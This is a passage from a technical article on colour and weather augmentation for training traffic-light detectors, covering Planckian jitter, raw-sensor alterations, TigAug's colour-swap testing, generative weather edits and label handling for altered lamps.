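| Textures (T1K+) | 71.4 | 77.4 | 80.5 |
| Social events (USED) | 59.9 | 60.0 | 64.1 |
| Flowers (Flowers-102) | 93.2 | 90.3 | 94.0 |

Ordinary jitter did better on flowers and vegetables, even though colour ought to help there. The paper attributes this to sharp pictures having enough shape and texture to make up for the missing colour. In a further test that supports this explanation, the researchers shrank the flower pictures to 64 pixels and enlarged them again, and accuracy was 49.2 per cent with ordinary jitter and 70.1 per cent with Planckian Jitter. A distant lamp has even less texture than a blurred flower, so keeping colour should help at least as much with distant lamps.

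The Planckian network depended on colour. Its accuracy fell from 89.0 to 21.4 per cent on grey versions of the flower images, while the ordinary network lost only 3.2 points.

Much of the benefit came from leaving out ordinary jitter's colour changes. In a smaller experiment, networks trained on CIFAR-100 classified flowers with 30.0 per cent accuracy after ordinary jitter, 42.8 after Planckian Jitter and 42.0 after changes to brightness and contrast alone. The shifts of illuminant add tolerance of coloured light. With Planckian Jitter, accuracy on birds and vegetables stayed almost constant between 4,000 and 14,000 K, although the test images were made with the same kind of colour change as the training images.

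Later researchers have used the idea for other purposes. *LumiCtrl* (2025) recolours pictures with daylight of different temperatures to teach image generators to control lighting. *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Planckian Jitter on simulated robot arms while varying the strength, direction and colour of the lighting. Planckian Jitter raised the success rate from 40.9 to 45.2 per cent, while ordinary jitter raised it to 51.3 per cent.

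Yang and colleagues' own network reached 70.2 per cent without colour augmentation. It processes eight copies of each image at different luminance levels, so that a brighter scene only changes the order of the copies, and then keeps the strongest response. It leaves hue and saturation unchanged. The network does not handle changes in the colour of the lighting, and they did not test it on traffic lights.

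### A lamp emits its own light

Planckian Jitter recolours everything in the picture as if it reflected the same light. *RAW-Adapter* (2025), a method for training vision models on unprocessed sensor data, gives the formula for what one colour channel of a sensor records from a surface:

x = ∫ ρ(λ) R(λ) L(λ) dλ

Here ρ is the strength of the light at each wavelength, R the share that the surface reflects, and L the sensitivity of the channel. A change of daylight alters ρ, and with it the recorded colour of a wall. A lit traffic light replaces the product ρR with its own emission E:

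x = ∫ E(λ) L(λ) dλ

Daylight no longer appears in the formula, although a low sun can add some light reflected from the lens. A lamp that is off only reflects light, so it behaves like the wall.

The camera then multiplies its channels by white-balance gains, which affect the wall and the lamp alike. Three situations follow:

| What happens | Grey wall in the image | Lit lamp in the image |
|---|---|---|
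| Daylight turns warmer and the camera corrects fully | stays grey | turns bluer |
| Daylight turns warmer and the camera's gains stay fixed | turns warmer | stays the same |
| Daylight stays the same and the camera's gains err towards warm | turns warmer | turns warmer |

Global illuminant jitter shifts the colours of wall and lamp together, so it imitates only the last row. It models a camera's white-balance errors reasonably well, but weather poorly. To imitate sunset, a team has to treat lamps and surroundings separately.

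White-balance errors are worth imitating. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (2019), Afifi and Brown found that these errors lowered the accuracy of six standard ImageNet classifiers by 10 to 11 percentage points. To imitate the errors, they collected 1,797 correctly balanced photographs and rendered each with five colour temperatures, from 2,850 to 7,500 K, in two photographic styles. For a new picture, their software finds the 25 photographs with the most similar colours and blends the colour changes recorded for them.

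They tested the method on real camera data rendered with the wrong white balance. The classifier AlexNet scored 73.4 per cent without colour augmentation, 77.1 with HSV jitter, 77.9 with random shifts of the RGB channels and 78.8 with imitated white-balance errors. The realistic errors therefore gained only one or two points over the cruder methods. However, the objects in this test keep their labels under any colour change. The comparison therefore doesn't measure the main advantage of realistic errors for traffic lights, which is that they need not include the large hue shifts that make labels false.

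### How far a realistic shift moves amber

A colour change can be physically realistic and still too large for a lamp. Kornia implements Planckian Jitter with 25 pairs of gains, from 3,000 to 15,000 K in steps of 500. It multiplies the red and blue channels, leaves green alone and clips the result. At 3,000 K it multiplies red by 1.67 and blue by almost zero, and at 15,000 K the factors are 0.75 and 1.49. Applied to lamp pixels, these gains have the following effect on hue:

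| Lamp pixel | Original | 3,000 K | 15,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (230, 30, 25) | 1.5° | 7° | 357° |
| Pinkish red (230, 40, 90) | 344° | 9° | 318° |
| Amber (255, 180, 0) | 42° | 42° | 56° |
| Amber at half brightness (128, 90, 0) | 42° | 25° | 56° |
| Green (0, 230, 153) | 160° | 120° | 179° |

The bright amber stays at a hue of 42 degrees at 3,000 K only because its red channel is already at its maximum. The same amber at half brightness drops to 25 degrees, a reddish orange. The dimmer amber's hue varies by 31 degrees over the full range of temperatures, whereas a margin of 7 degrees either way allows 14. At the blue end of the range, the pinkish red turns purple.

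A range of 5,000 to 10,000 K keeps the dimmer amber between 36 and 49 degrees, within the margin. The pinkish red shifts no further than 331 degrees, which still counts as red. A team can set this range in Kornia by selecting entries 4 to 14 of the table. Albumentations' *PlanckianJitter* accepts the temperatures directly, with a default range of 3,000 to 15,000 K. It can also draw them from a bell curve centred on 6,500 K, which makes large shifts rarer.

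### Altering raw sensor data

Every operation so far starts from a finished image, in which the camera has already balanced, compressed and clipped the colours. A more faithful method alters the raw sensor readings and then runs the camera's processing on the result.

The order matters most for bright lamps. The red lamp at (3000, 900, 500) on the 12-bit scale turned amber when a converter divided its values by 4 and clipped them, giving (255, 225, 125). Halving the brightness of this finished pixel leaves its hue at 46 degrees. Halving the raw values before conversion gives (255, 113, 63) and a hue of about 16 degrees, and quartering them restores the original 10 degrees. A shorter exposure would have the same effect. Scaling the raw values cannot recover the colour of a lamp that saturated the sensor, because the raw data no longer contain it.

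Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues (2022), in *Rawgment*, applied this idea to detecting people. They trained on 18,880 mostly well-lit images and tested on 2,800 images taken in extreme darkness or strong contrast, about half of them with camera shake. The scores are average precision out of 100, the single-class version of mAP, for training with colour and blur alterations:

| Where the alterations happen | Camera processing | Average precision |
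|---|---|---|
| After processing | Simple brightness curve | 20.4 |
| On raw data | Simple brightness curve | 43.3 |
| On raw data, with corrected noise | Simple brightness curve | 45.3 |
| After processing | Elaborate, tuned by experts | 46.8 |
| On raw data, with corrected noise | Brightness curve tuned in training | 48.3 |

The paper's main claim, that the method doubles accuracy, holds with the simple curve. But the best version gains only 1.5 points over ordinary augmentation applied after good camera processing. Yoshimura and colleagues could not combine raw-image alterations with the elaborate processing because of hardware limits. The experiment tested detection of people, who have no colour label, so it also leaves open how well the method preserves signal states.

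The noise correction deals with an error that matters for small lamps. Light arrives as separate photons, and the variance of the resulting noise is proportional to the signal. Halving every raw value divides this variance by four, but a real scene with half the light would have half the variance. Simple darkening therefore makes images that are too clean. To imitate a fraction p of the original light, Yoshimura and colleagues add random noise with variance

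p(1 − p)gαμ + (1 − p²)(g²σ_d² + σ_r²)

where μ is the original pixel value, g the camera's gain, α the sensor's efficiency, and σ_d and σ_r the electronic noise before and after amplification. With photon noise alone, half the light makes a lamp's hue in the raw data about 1.4 times as variable, whereas simple halving leaves its variability unchanged.

The method needs measurements from each type of sensor, but no special equipment. Yoshimura and colleagues photographed a colour chart in bursts of 100 frames at three gain settings. They calculated the mean and variance of each sampled pixel over time and fitted a straight line for each gain.

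In *Improved Mapping Between Illuminations and Sensors for RAW Images*, Punnappurath, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that multiplying the channels of a raw image reproduces a change of light exactly only for grey and white surfaces. They photographed objects with four cameras under 390 lights. For coloured surfaces, the average angle between the scaled and real colours in RGB space was 4.5 to 5.8 degrees, depending on the camera. A small neural network that predicts a full colour matrix reduced this to between 3.3 and 5.2 degrees.

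A white-balance error is simpler to imitate, because white balance itself scales the channels. Scaling the raw channels therefore imitates the error correctly for both walls and lamps. Punnappurath and colleagues' network would be better for imitating a change of daylight, but only outside the lamps, because it was trained on surfaces that reflect light.

The main obstacle is the shortage of raw images. *Making the Discrete Continuous* (2026), which darkens raw images to test person detectors, contrasts raw collections of a few thousand images with the million in ImageNet. Software can estimate raw values from processed images, but its estimate of a clipped lamp's colour is only a guess.

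### Measuring the cameras in use

Some published augmentation ranges are deliberately extreme. *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* (2025) recolours training images with standard light sources that range from incandescent bulbs to fluorescent tubes, while acknowledging that real white balance may never produce such colours. That is acceptable for estimating the colour of light, but a traffic-light team has no reason to spend its small hue margin on errors its cameras don't make. It can measure the real errors:

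1. Photograph a grey card with each camera model in sun, shade, dusk, tunnels and street lighting, and record the white-balance gains that the camera chose.
2. Calculate the gains that would have made the card grey, and divide the chosen gains by them.
3. Store the resulting red and blue errors in pairs, relative to green.
4. During training, draw a pair at random and multiply the raw channels by it before any clipping.
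5. Run the lamps through the full process and check that their hues stay within the class margin.

Storing the errors in pairs avoids assuming that a single temperature can describe every light. LED street lamps and tunnel lights may not lie on the black-body curve. *Off the Planckian Locus* (2025) corrected a phone camera's colours under LED lights. Interpolating by temperature between seven LED sources gave an error of 28.3 degrees, compared with 3.6 for a network using both chromaticity coordinates. A standard method that interpolates by temperature between sources near the curve gave an error of 4.5 degrees, so temperature still works tolerably if the calibration is sound.

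Until a team has its own measurements, it can start from published ranges for raw data. Yoshimura and colleagues multiply each channel by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2. *RAW-Adapter* multiplies red and blue by factors between 0.9 and 1.1 and sets the green factor so that the three add up to 3. If a camera applies only a power curve of 1/2.2, the hue of the amber example pixel ranges from 35 to 51 degrees with the first method and from 37 to 48 with the second. Only the second stays within 7 degrees of the original 42. A real camera's colour matrix may widen both ranges, so step 5 is still necessary.

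If the measured errors alone move lamp colours across the margin, the problem is in the camera's images. Narrower augmentation will not help, because the camera will produce the same ambiguous colours on the road.

### Leaving the lamp unaltered

A team can also alter everything in the scene except the lamps. The software traces each lamp, changes the image and copies the original lamp pixels back. Lamp colours stay correct however strong the alteration. The result resembles the second row of the earlier table, where daylight changes while the camera's gains stay fixed.

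If only traffic lights keep their original colours, a detector can learn to look for small patches that don't match their surroundings. This mismatch reliably identifies traffic lights in training but does not exist on the road. It is especially strong for small lamps, since a lamp of 3 × 3 pixels contains only 9 pixels but has 16 around its edge. A tight mask also leaves the lamp's halo exposed to colour changes, and the halo may hold the only surviving colour of an overexposed lamp.

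In the closest experiment, the car-paint study, Orrú and colleagues kept each vehicle sharp and blurred the background. This raised the average accuracy over classes from 77.3 to 78.1 per cent, again less than the variation between splits. The seam between the sharp and blurred areas could do little harm there, because every picture contained a vehicle and the outline did not reveal its colour. In traffic-light detection, the seam would show the model where the lamp is.

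The risk is lower if the mask includes the halo and fades out gradually. The software can also leave random patches of wall, sky and car unaltered, so that a seam no longer predicts a lamp. The team can then test whether the trained detector has learned the shortcut by running it on pictures whose unaltered patches contain no lamps and checking whether it detects traffic lights there.

Masking every image would also teach the model that a scene's colour cast never affects the lamp. A real white-balance error affects the lamp too, so some training images should have the same error applied across the whole image. A classifier that receives only crops located by another model gains less from the seam, so masking is safer at that stage.

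### One draw for a whole clip

Models that take video as input need the same hue shift for every frame of a clip. If the software draws a new shift for each frame, a steady lamp appears to change colour. With shifts of up to 7 degrees either way, two neighbouring frames can differ by 14 degrees, which is almost the gap between red and amber in the earlier example. The model then learns to ignore such jumps, although a real change from amber to red can look much the same.

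One draw for the whole clip avoids this because every frame changes by the same amount. If the alteration represents a change in the scene's light, all cameras that show the same moment should also share the draw. Yang and colleagues applied one luminance change to both of their robot's cameras. White-balance errors can differ between cameras, so each camera can have its own draw for them. Kornia's *same_on_batch* option gives every image in a batch the same alteration. This works when the batch is a single clip, but if it contains several clips, they all receive the same shift.

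Sensor noise is the exception, because a real sensor produces new noise in every frame. A camera's white balance can also drift during a drive, for example on leaving a tunnel. A gradual change between two draws imitates this drift better than a constant error and still avoids sudden jumps in the lamp's colour.

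## How to change the label together with the image

The limits in the previous section all serve to keep the original label true. A team can also drop that aim, turn a red lamp green on purpose and change the label to "green". The pair (x, y) then becomes (f(x), g(y)), where g changes the label to match what f did to the image. The new label is correct if

y(T(x)) = g(y(x))

When an augmentation changes the lamp's colour, keeping the original label trains the model to ignore colour (invariance), while changing the label to match trains it to change its prediction with the colour (equivariance). With a matching label, the photograph and its recoloured copy show the same street under different signals, so the model has to predict the state from the lamp rather than the street.

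This method only works when we know how the label should change with the image. Shifting a red lamp's hue to 160 degrees makes it green, but shifting it by 20 degrees makes it an ambiguous orange, which no rule for swapping classes covers.

### Two rules for a model's output

Researchers at Fudan and Tongji universities in Shanghai published *TigAug* in July 2025. Their tool alters labelled photographs of traffic lights, tests detectors on the results and then retrains the detectors on similar images. It relies on two metamorphic relations, which are rules for how a model's output on an altered image should relate to its output on the original. Write m[i] for the output of detector m on image i, and τ for an alteration. After a change of weather or camera, the output should stay the same:

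m[τ(i)] = m[i]

After a change to the traffic lights themselves, the output should change in the same way:

m[τ(i)] = τ(m[i])

If the software adds fog to a photograph of a red light, the detector should still report a red light in the same place. If the software turns the light green, the detector should report a green light.

Neither formula contains the true label, so a team could in principle run these tests on unlabelled footage. But a consistently wrong detector can also pass them. If it calls a red lamp green, and then calls the same lamp red after the swap, both answers are wrong and the second relation still holds. The researchers avoid this by updating the labels along with the images and scoring the detector against them, using mAP averaged over ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

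Four of the twelve alterations imitate weather (rain, snow, fog and lens flare) and three imitate camera faults (overexposure, underexposure and motion blur). The other five change the lights by swapping their colours, moving them, adding copies, rotating them or shrinking them.

### The colour swap step by step

The swap works on whole traffic lights, including the housing:

1. Cut out every red and green light along its labelled box, and fill the hole with Photoshop's content-aware patch.
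2. Change the hue in HSV so that red becomes green and green becomes red.
3. Change the state in the label.
4. Flip the light upside down, so that red stays at the top of the housing.
5. Paste the light back with an image-fusion method such as Poisson blending.

Yellow lights stay as they are. All the red and green lights in an image change together, so lights that matched before still match afterwards. An earlier tool by Bai and colleagues (2021) painted each bulb in one flat colour, such as pure red, and needed a separate label for the bulb. Changing the hue instead keeps the bulb's shading and needs only the usual bounding box.

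The second step must rotate red and green hues in opposite directions. The red example pixel has a hue of 1.5 degrees and the green one 160, so the rotation is +158.5 degrees for red and −158.5 for green. Rotating both by +158.5 would move green to 318.5 degrees, a magenta just outside the red range of the HSV rule used earlier.

Without the flip, a vertical light whose colours have been swapped would show green at the top. Arrows complicate this, because mirroring a light top to bottom leaves a left arrow pointing left but makes a straight-ahead arrow point down, while rotating the light by 180 degrees makes a left arrow point right. The researchers handle arrows separately, so that a "stop left" light becomes "go left".

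Rotating a whole light can also mean it needs a new label. If a horizontal light is turned 90 degrees clockwise, its left arrow points straight ahead. When the tool turns vertical lights horizontal, it puts red on the left. Horizontal lights in Japan have red on the right, so a team there would have to turn them the other way.

Blending can spoil the colour change after the label has been set. Poisson blending keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels inside the pasted patch but takes the border colours from the photograph, and it spreads any mismatch at the border through the patch. Suppose the box around a green light is too large and has blue sky (120, 170, 230) along its whole border, and the software rotates the hue of every pixel in the box. The sky turns yellow (230, 219, 120), and the lamp turns the correct red (230, 5, 0). To restore the sky at the border, the blending adds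 (−110, −49, +110) to every pixel in the patch. After clipping, the lamp labelled "red" is (120, 0, 110), a purple with a hue of 305 degrees.

This calculation assumes the worst case, in which the rotation also covers the background. Rotating only the bright, saturated pixels of the lamp removes this error. A team should still measure the lamp's colour after blending, because the model will receive the blended image.

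### What retraining improved

The researchers used LISA, with 36,265 images after cleaning, and the Bosch data, with 10,300. They split each set 4:1:1 into training, validation and test images, trained four detectors on each set, and tested them on original and altered images. They then retrained each detector twelve times, each time adding a random fifth of the altered training images from a single alteration. The last column of the table averages those twelve versions.

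| Detector and data | Original model, original images | Original model, altered images | Retrained models, original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, LISA | 0.615 | 0.422 | 0.615 |
| YOLOX, LISA | 0.624 | 0.426 | 0.628 |
| Faster R-CNN, LISA | 0.459 | 0.212 | 0.443 |
| SSD, LISA | 0.315 | 0.168 | 0.326 |
| YOLOv5, Bosch | 0.283 | 0.163 | 0.292 |
| YOLOX, Bosch | 0.220 | 0.156 | 0.225 |
| Faster R-CNN, Bosch | 0.155 | 0.081 | 0.153 |
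| SSD, Bosch | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.065 |

On average, mAP was 39.8 per cent lower on altered images than on the originals. Retraining raised the scores on altered images by an average of 67.5 per cent. Both figures are averages of relative changes, so SSD on the Bosch data, which hardly worked to begin with, counts as much as YOLOX on LISA.

Rotating the lights caused the largest drop, 63.9 per cent, and shrinking them caused the smallest, 17.1 per cent. Motion blur caused a drop of 63.5 per cent. The blur is 15 pixels long and the median light in the Bosch data is about 8.6 pixels wide, so after a sideways blur, a light of that width contributes at most 57 per cent of any pixel's colour.

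The drops do not measure how often a detector misread a colour, because mAP also falls when a detector misses a light or misplaces its box. For a light 9 pixels wide, a predicted box shifted one pixel sideways has an overlap of 0.8, which fails at the three strictest thresholds even if the state is right. The example errors include all of these, as well as car tail lights that a detector mistook for traffic lights.

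The gain of 67.5 per cent is a weak guide to performance on real roads, because the same software with the same settings altered both the training and the test images. A detector trained on fog made by this software will do better on test images with the same kind of fog. After training on all twelve alterations at once, YOLOv5 had adapted so well that it scored 0.608 on all the altered LISA images together, almost as high as the original model scored on the original photographs.

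Retraining changed little on real photographs. The scores of Faster R-CNN fell slightly on both data sets, and those of the other detectors stayed level or rose slightly, so adding the altered images did little harm to detection under ordinary conditions. Even the small gains may not come from the alterations, because the retrained models also saw more images in total and the study did not compare them with a model trained on extra unaltered copies. The researchers did not test real photographs of fog separately, so the effect on detection in real fog is unclear.

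Rotation is the change that most plausibly brings a real benefit, because some signals are horizontal and a detector that has only seen vertical ones needs examples of them. It also produced the largest gain on altered images, 210.5 per cent on LISA and 118.7 per cent on Bosch. A test on photographs from a city with horizontal signals would show whether rotated copies are good enough.

The colour swap cannot reduce the shortage of amber lights, because it leaves them unchanged. Turning a red light into an amber one would require moving the lit lamp to the middle of the housing as well as changing its hue.

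The tool takes 0.88 seconds per image on average and up to 3.03 seconds for a colour swap. Retraining a detector takes about 14 hours with one alteration and 36 with all twelve.

### Natural-looking images with wrong labels

Three graduate students judged whether the altered LISA images looked natural, which took two person-months. They rejected 27.9 per cent on average. The rejection rate was under 10 per cent for rain, camera faults and shrinking, and between 32 and 56 per cent for everything else, including the colour swap. The researchers attribute the unnatural swaps to oversized bounding boxes, which include too much background in the pasted patch.

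Removing the rejected images from the training data made little difference to the scores, and the researchers conclude that teams can use the images without cleaning them by hand. That may hold for images rejected for a clumsy seam, but in many of the rejected snow and fog images even people could not see the light. These images break the first relation's assumption, since a detector loses points for correctly reporting that no light is visible. Some of the 50.3 per cent drop in fog is therefore a fault of the test. Training on such images rewards a detector for reporting a light that is not visible, which would also explain why models trained on uncleaned data mostly scored slightly higher on the uncleaned test images.

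A label can also be wrong when the image looks natural. The reviewers judged only whether the pictures looked natural, without knowing which alterations the software had applied. A clean hue rotation leaves no visible trace, so if a bug changed the lamp but not the label, the image would pass. It would also pass if the original annotator had chosen the wrong state, because the swap would turn one wrong label into another.

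The tool's simulated overexposure causes a subtler mismatch between an image's appearance and its label. The tool brightens images by raising the lightness channel of HSL, a colour model related to HSV. Full lightness in HSL is white and the hue stays constant, so a red lamp fades through pink to white. The simulation therefore does not reproduce the clipping described earlier, which can make an overexposed red lamp look amber.

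Some data sets also contain labels that depend indirectly on the signal, such as the path the car took. If software turns a red light green in a recording where the car stopped, the light's new label is correct, but the recording now trains a driving model to stop at green. Changing the light's label is enough only when the model learns nothing else from the image.

### Weather edits that repaint the lamp

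Generative models can turn a sunny street into a rainy or dark one far more convincingly than a layer of artificial fog can. Most of them are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt and other inputs. A driving world model works similarly but generates the video that a car's cameras would record. The first relation should apply to such edits, since rain does not change a signal's state. However, the model often repaints every pixel, including those of the lamp, and the lamp's new colour depends on the model's inputs.

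*AtteConDA* (Noguchi, 2026) guides a diffusion model with three maps extracted from the original photograph, which show the class of each pixel, the relative depth and the edges. The class map can mark a traffic light but not its state, and the other two contain no colour. The prompt includes a short caption of the scene, which might mention a red light but isn't guaranteed to. Noguchi acknowledges that the maps leave out signal state and that labels that depend on it may need rechecking.

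The lamp's small size makes this worse. The model compresses images of 512 × 512 pixels to a grid of 64 × 64 cells. Waymo's front camera records 1,920 × 1,280 pixels, so each cell covers about 30 × 20 original pixels and can contain an entire distant traffic light.

Noguchi tested whether traffic objects survive editing by running a second detector, Grounding DINO, on 3,048 Waymo photographs and their edited versions. The F1 score for agreement between the two sets of detections was 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.079 for the older method DGInStyle. If both versions yield the same number of detections, a score of 0.107 means that about one detection in nine has a match. The score covers cars and other objects as well as lights, and some of the loss may come from the detector, but the score is too low to justify reusing labels for small objects without checking them.

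General-purpose image editors take the photograph as input, so they at least have the lamp's colour to work from. *CLAP* (2026) uses one such editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, to add rain or dusk to driving scenes, and keeps the car's original path as the label. The prompts list what the editor must preserve, including the road geometry and lane markings, but the list omits traffic lights. The dusk prompt also allows changes to "the weather, lighting, and sky", so an editor could change the signals as part of the "lighting". A more precise prompt would name each traffic light and its state.

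Soroco, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonComposer*, write that changing the overall appearance of a driving scene almost always corrupts some of its traffic details. In one of their examples, a comparison method edited the first frame with an image editor, then had a video model continue from it. The edit turned the scene into a sunny autumn day but also added a false yellow traffic light. Checking the edited frame could have caught this error.

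The same comparison method gives depth a weight of 0.9 and the original video only 0.1, because with more weight on the original, the model did not produce the requested weather. But the original video carries the lamp's colour, so reducing its weight also weakens the colour information.

Pairs of real videos can cause errors too. Soroco and colleagues train on recordings of the same route on different days, and the light at a junction may be red on one day and green on the next. They filter out stretches where one car waits while the other drives on, but the lamps in the remaining frames can still differ. An editor trained on such pairs may learn that a signal can change with the weather. Their model preserved lane markings and the appearance of cars better than the comparison method, but those scores do not measure whether it preserved the signal state.

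No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to report what share of traffic lights keep their state when the weather in an image is edited. The evidence consists of single examples, general scores for objects, and developers' precautions.

### Giving the generator the signal state

A more reliable approach is to tell the generator what each light should show. In *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, NVIDIA's Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) draw lanes, poles, signs and traffic lights into a map video and vary the weather through text prompts. The map fixes where the lights are, but position alone does not determine colour, so a team that needs correct states has to encode those as well.

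The ZYT AI Team's *ZYT-World* (2026) generates every frame from a layout in which boxes mark the position of each traffic light and markers encode its colour and direction. The software draws the layout at full resolution and rearranges its pixels into extra channels instead of shrinking it, so averaging does not erase small markers. Changing a red marker to green changes both the requested image and its label, which builds the second metamorphic relation into the generator.

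The training markers come from the cars' own perception software, without human correction. The team notes that this software misses objects, reports false ones and gives output that jitters from frame to frame. If it sometimes labels a red lamp green, the generator trains on green markers next to red lamps and learns to follow the marker less strictly. The requested state is therefore only a proposed label until someone has checked the picture.

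Another way to protect a traffic light is to use a mask, which limits where the editor can paint. *AutoMT* (2025), a testing tool, adds objects such as pedestrians with a diffusion editor that works only inside a marked region, so a traffic light outside that region stays unchanged in the edited photograph. The tool then passes the photograph to a video generator, which creates the following frames from the photograph and the car's motion. These frames are generated in full, so the mask does not protect the light in them.

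When an augmentation changes the weather, a mask around each lamp can preserve its original pixels, though this risks the visible seams described in the previous section. Masking suits rain better than night, because a lamp copied from a daytime photograph has the right colour but lacks the glow and overexposed centre that a camera records in the dark.

### Checking each lamp after the edit

The most specific check comes from Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonWeaver*, who change the colour of traffic lights on purpose to train an image editor. They crop and enlarge a light, edit it, and blend it back with the Poisson method. An edited light has to meet three conditions:

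- A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, confirms that the crop shows a plausible traffic light.
- The colour that the model reads matches the colour requested.
- The edges in the crop are similar enough to those in the original, so the housing and background have kept their shape.

The second condition compares the image with the label, which a naturalness review does not do. Traffic lights account for 437 of the 16,412 local edits across four driving data sets, or less than 3 per cent. For real photographs of the same place on different days, the researchers can include a changed signal in the editing instruction to avoid teaching the editor that signals change by themselves.

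Other checks are too coarse to catch small errors in a traffic light. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) uses an automatic validator to find edits that changed the road. *AutoWeather4D* (2026) converts Waymo scenes to fog, rain, snow or midnight. It uses CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to measure whether the result matches the request. A few wrong pixels in a lamp would hardly affect that measurement.

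In *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xiang, Rastogi and Zhang (2025) found missing and unlit traffic lights among the typical faults in videos generated from text alone. Their evaluator checks enlarged crops of the lights, but it combines the answers with many others into one score and keeps every clip above 0.2, so a clip with one wrong light can pass if the rest is good. Adding unfiltered clips to real training data could make perception models worse, while filtered clips improved them. The models had to detect, track and outline objects, so the benefit may not extend to reading signals.

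Work on vehicle lights suggests that checks should be strictest on whether the old lamp is off. *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compared editors that switch brake lights and turn signals on and off, and used a vision-language model to read the results. For every editor, switching a light off was harder than switching it on. Changing a traffic light from red to green requires both, so a likely failure is that both lamps are lit. A check only for visible green would miss this error. In Britain or Germany, if an edit from red to amber left the red lit, the result would be a valid signal with a different meaning.

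For weather edits, a team can apply the same idea to every labelled lamp. It uses a classifier that had no part in the editing to read the lamp's state in the original and edited crops, and keeps the lamp only if both readings match the label. It also has to search the rest of the picture for lights that the generator added. Suppose an edit makes the labels of 100 out of 1,000 lamps wrong, and the check rejects 95 per cent of those lamps while accepting 97 per cent of the others. Then 873 correctly labelled lamps and 5 wrongly labelled ones remain, so the share of wrong labels falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

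The same filter can remove most of the amber lights. The HSV rule of Bao and colleagues would need little compute to check colour, but in its worst batch it recognised only 42 per cent of yellow lights. If 30 of 1,000 correctly edited lamps are amber, about 13 of them pass, along with 941 of the other 970, and amber's share falls from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. People should review the rejected ambers before the team discards them.

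When the check finds that a light labelled red is now clearly green, the team can discard the image or correct the label. Correcting the label is safe for a model that only classifies signals. If the data also record how the car drove, discarding the image is better, because the car was responding to the original red light.

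## How to train on altered images whose label is in doubt

When an altered lamp is clearly green, a team knows which label it needs. An orange halfway between red and amber is harder to label, and a purple lamp has no correct state. For such images, a team can keep the original label, soften it, give the image less weight, mark the lamp as unknown, or discard the image.

### What each choice does to the loss

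A soft label is a training target that spreads probability over several classes. Let q_k be the target probability of class k, p_k the model's probability for it, and w the weight of the image. The cross-entropy loss is then

L = −w Σ q_k log p_k

With an ordinary hard label, q is 1 for one class and 0 for the others. Suppose an orange lamp has a target of 0.2 for red and 0.8 for amber, with a weight of 1. A model that outputs exactly those probabilities has a loss of 0.50, the lowest possible. A model that outputs 0.01 for red and 0.99 for amber has a loss of 0.93, and one that outputs the reverse has a loss of 3.69. The soft label therefore penalises overconfidence as well as the wrong choice.

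Weights work differently. Among images that look alike, the output with the lowest total loss is the weighted average of their targets:

p = Σ w_i q_i / Σ w_i

Lowering the weight of a doubtful image therefore helps only if other images show the same colour with a better label. In the earlier example of wide hue jitter, amber's own hue had 50 lamps labelled "red" for every 3 labelled "amber", so the best output there was 94 per cent red. Cutting the weight of those reds to a tenth lowers this to 63 per cent, and cutting it to a hundredth lowers it to 14 per cent. No correctly labelled lamps have a purple hue, so the best output there stays "red" however small the weight of the altered reds.

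Marking a lamp as unknown can mean either adding a fifth output, "unknown", and training the model to choose it for purple lamps, or leaving the lamp out of the loss, so that the model gets no training signal from it. A fifth output could warn the car that its camera's colours are wrong, but driving data often use "unknown" for something else. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that 71.7 per cent of the signal states in that data set were missing or unknown, mainly because a car's cameras capture only the lights for its own approach. Merging such records with purple lamps would create a class with no common appearance.

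Yan and colleagues inferred missing traffic-light states from the movement of traffic. For example, a car that approaches the stop line fast without slowing most likely has a green light. The estimated rate of red-light running in the data fell from 15.7 to 2.9 per cent, partly because the method favours light states that fit the cars' movements. Traffic movement can help label a real lamp of doubtful colour, but not one altered in the image, because the drivers responded to the original light.

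### An algorithm for choosing

The algorithm needs the hue range of each state in the team's own data. In this example, red runs from 320 through 0 to 20 degrees, amber from 35 to 100 and green from 100 to 190. The edges at 20 and 35 come from the earlier example of class margins, and the others come from the labelling rule of Bao and colleagues. Their limits between red and yellow do not suit this example because the two ranges overlap and leave no gap.

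For each lit lamp in an altered copy:

1. Draw the alteration and apply it, together with every later step such as noise and compression.
2. Measure the lamp's hue from its unclipped lit pixels, as for the class margins. If no such pixels remain, or their average is too dark or grey for a reliable hue, go to step 6.
3. If the hue is in the range of the original state, keep the label.
4. If it is in the range of another state, correct the label or discard the image.
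5. If it lies in the gap between red and amber, and the original state was one of the two, use a soft label. At hue h, amber gets (h − 20)/15 and red gets the rest.
6. In every other case, leave the lamp out of the loss.

The table shows three results for the vivid red lamp (230, 30, 25), whose hue is 1.5 degrees.

| Hue shift | Altered pixel | New hue | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8° | (230, 57, 25), red | 9.5° | Keep "red" |
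| +30.5° | (230, 134, 25), amber | 32° | Soft label: 0.8 amber, 0.2 red |
| −60° | (230, 25, 225), purple | 301.5° | Leave out of the loss |

The straight line in step 5 is an assumption, since the team has almost no real lamps in the gap from which to estimate probabilities. Votes from human annotators would be better, so that if eight out of ten call the altered crop amber, the target for amber is 0.8. Softening the label also has an advantage over discarding the image, because the edges come from a limited sample and some lamps on the road will fall in the gap. Without training examples there, the model's output for those lamps could be anything.

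A detector normally treats everything without a label as background, so deleting the label of a lamp that augmentation has turned purple trains the detector to ignore lamps. The team can instead keep the box labelled "traffic light" and switch off only the part of the loss that concerns the lamp's state.

Discarding images can also introduce a bias. Suppose the software shifts hues by up to 30 degrees either way, and the team discards every image in which the lamp leaves its range. An amber lamp at 42.4 degrees stays in its range only for shifts above −7.4 degrees, while a red lamp at 1.5 and a green one at 160 stay in theirs down to −30. Every remaining image with a strong negative shift therefore shows red or green, and the model can learn that this colour cast rules out amber. Leaving lamps out of the loss has the same effect. A team can spot the problem by recording the rejection rate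 for each state, and fix it by narrowing the range of hue shifts for all images.

### Lower confidence for stronger alterations

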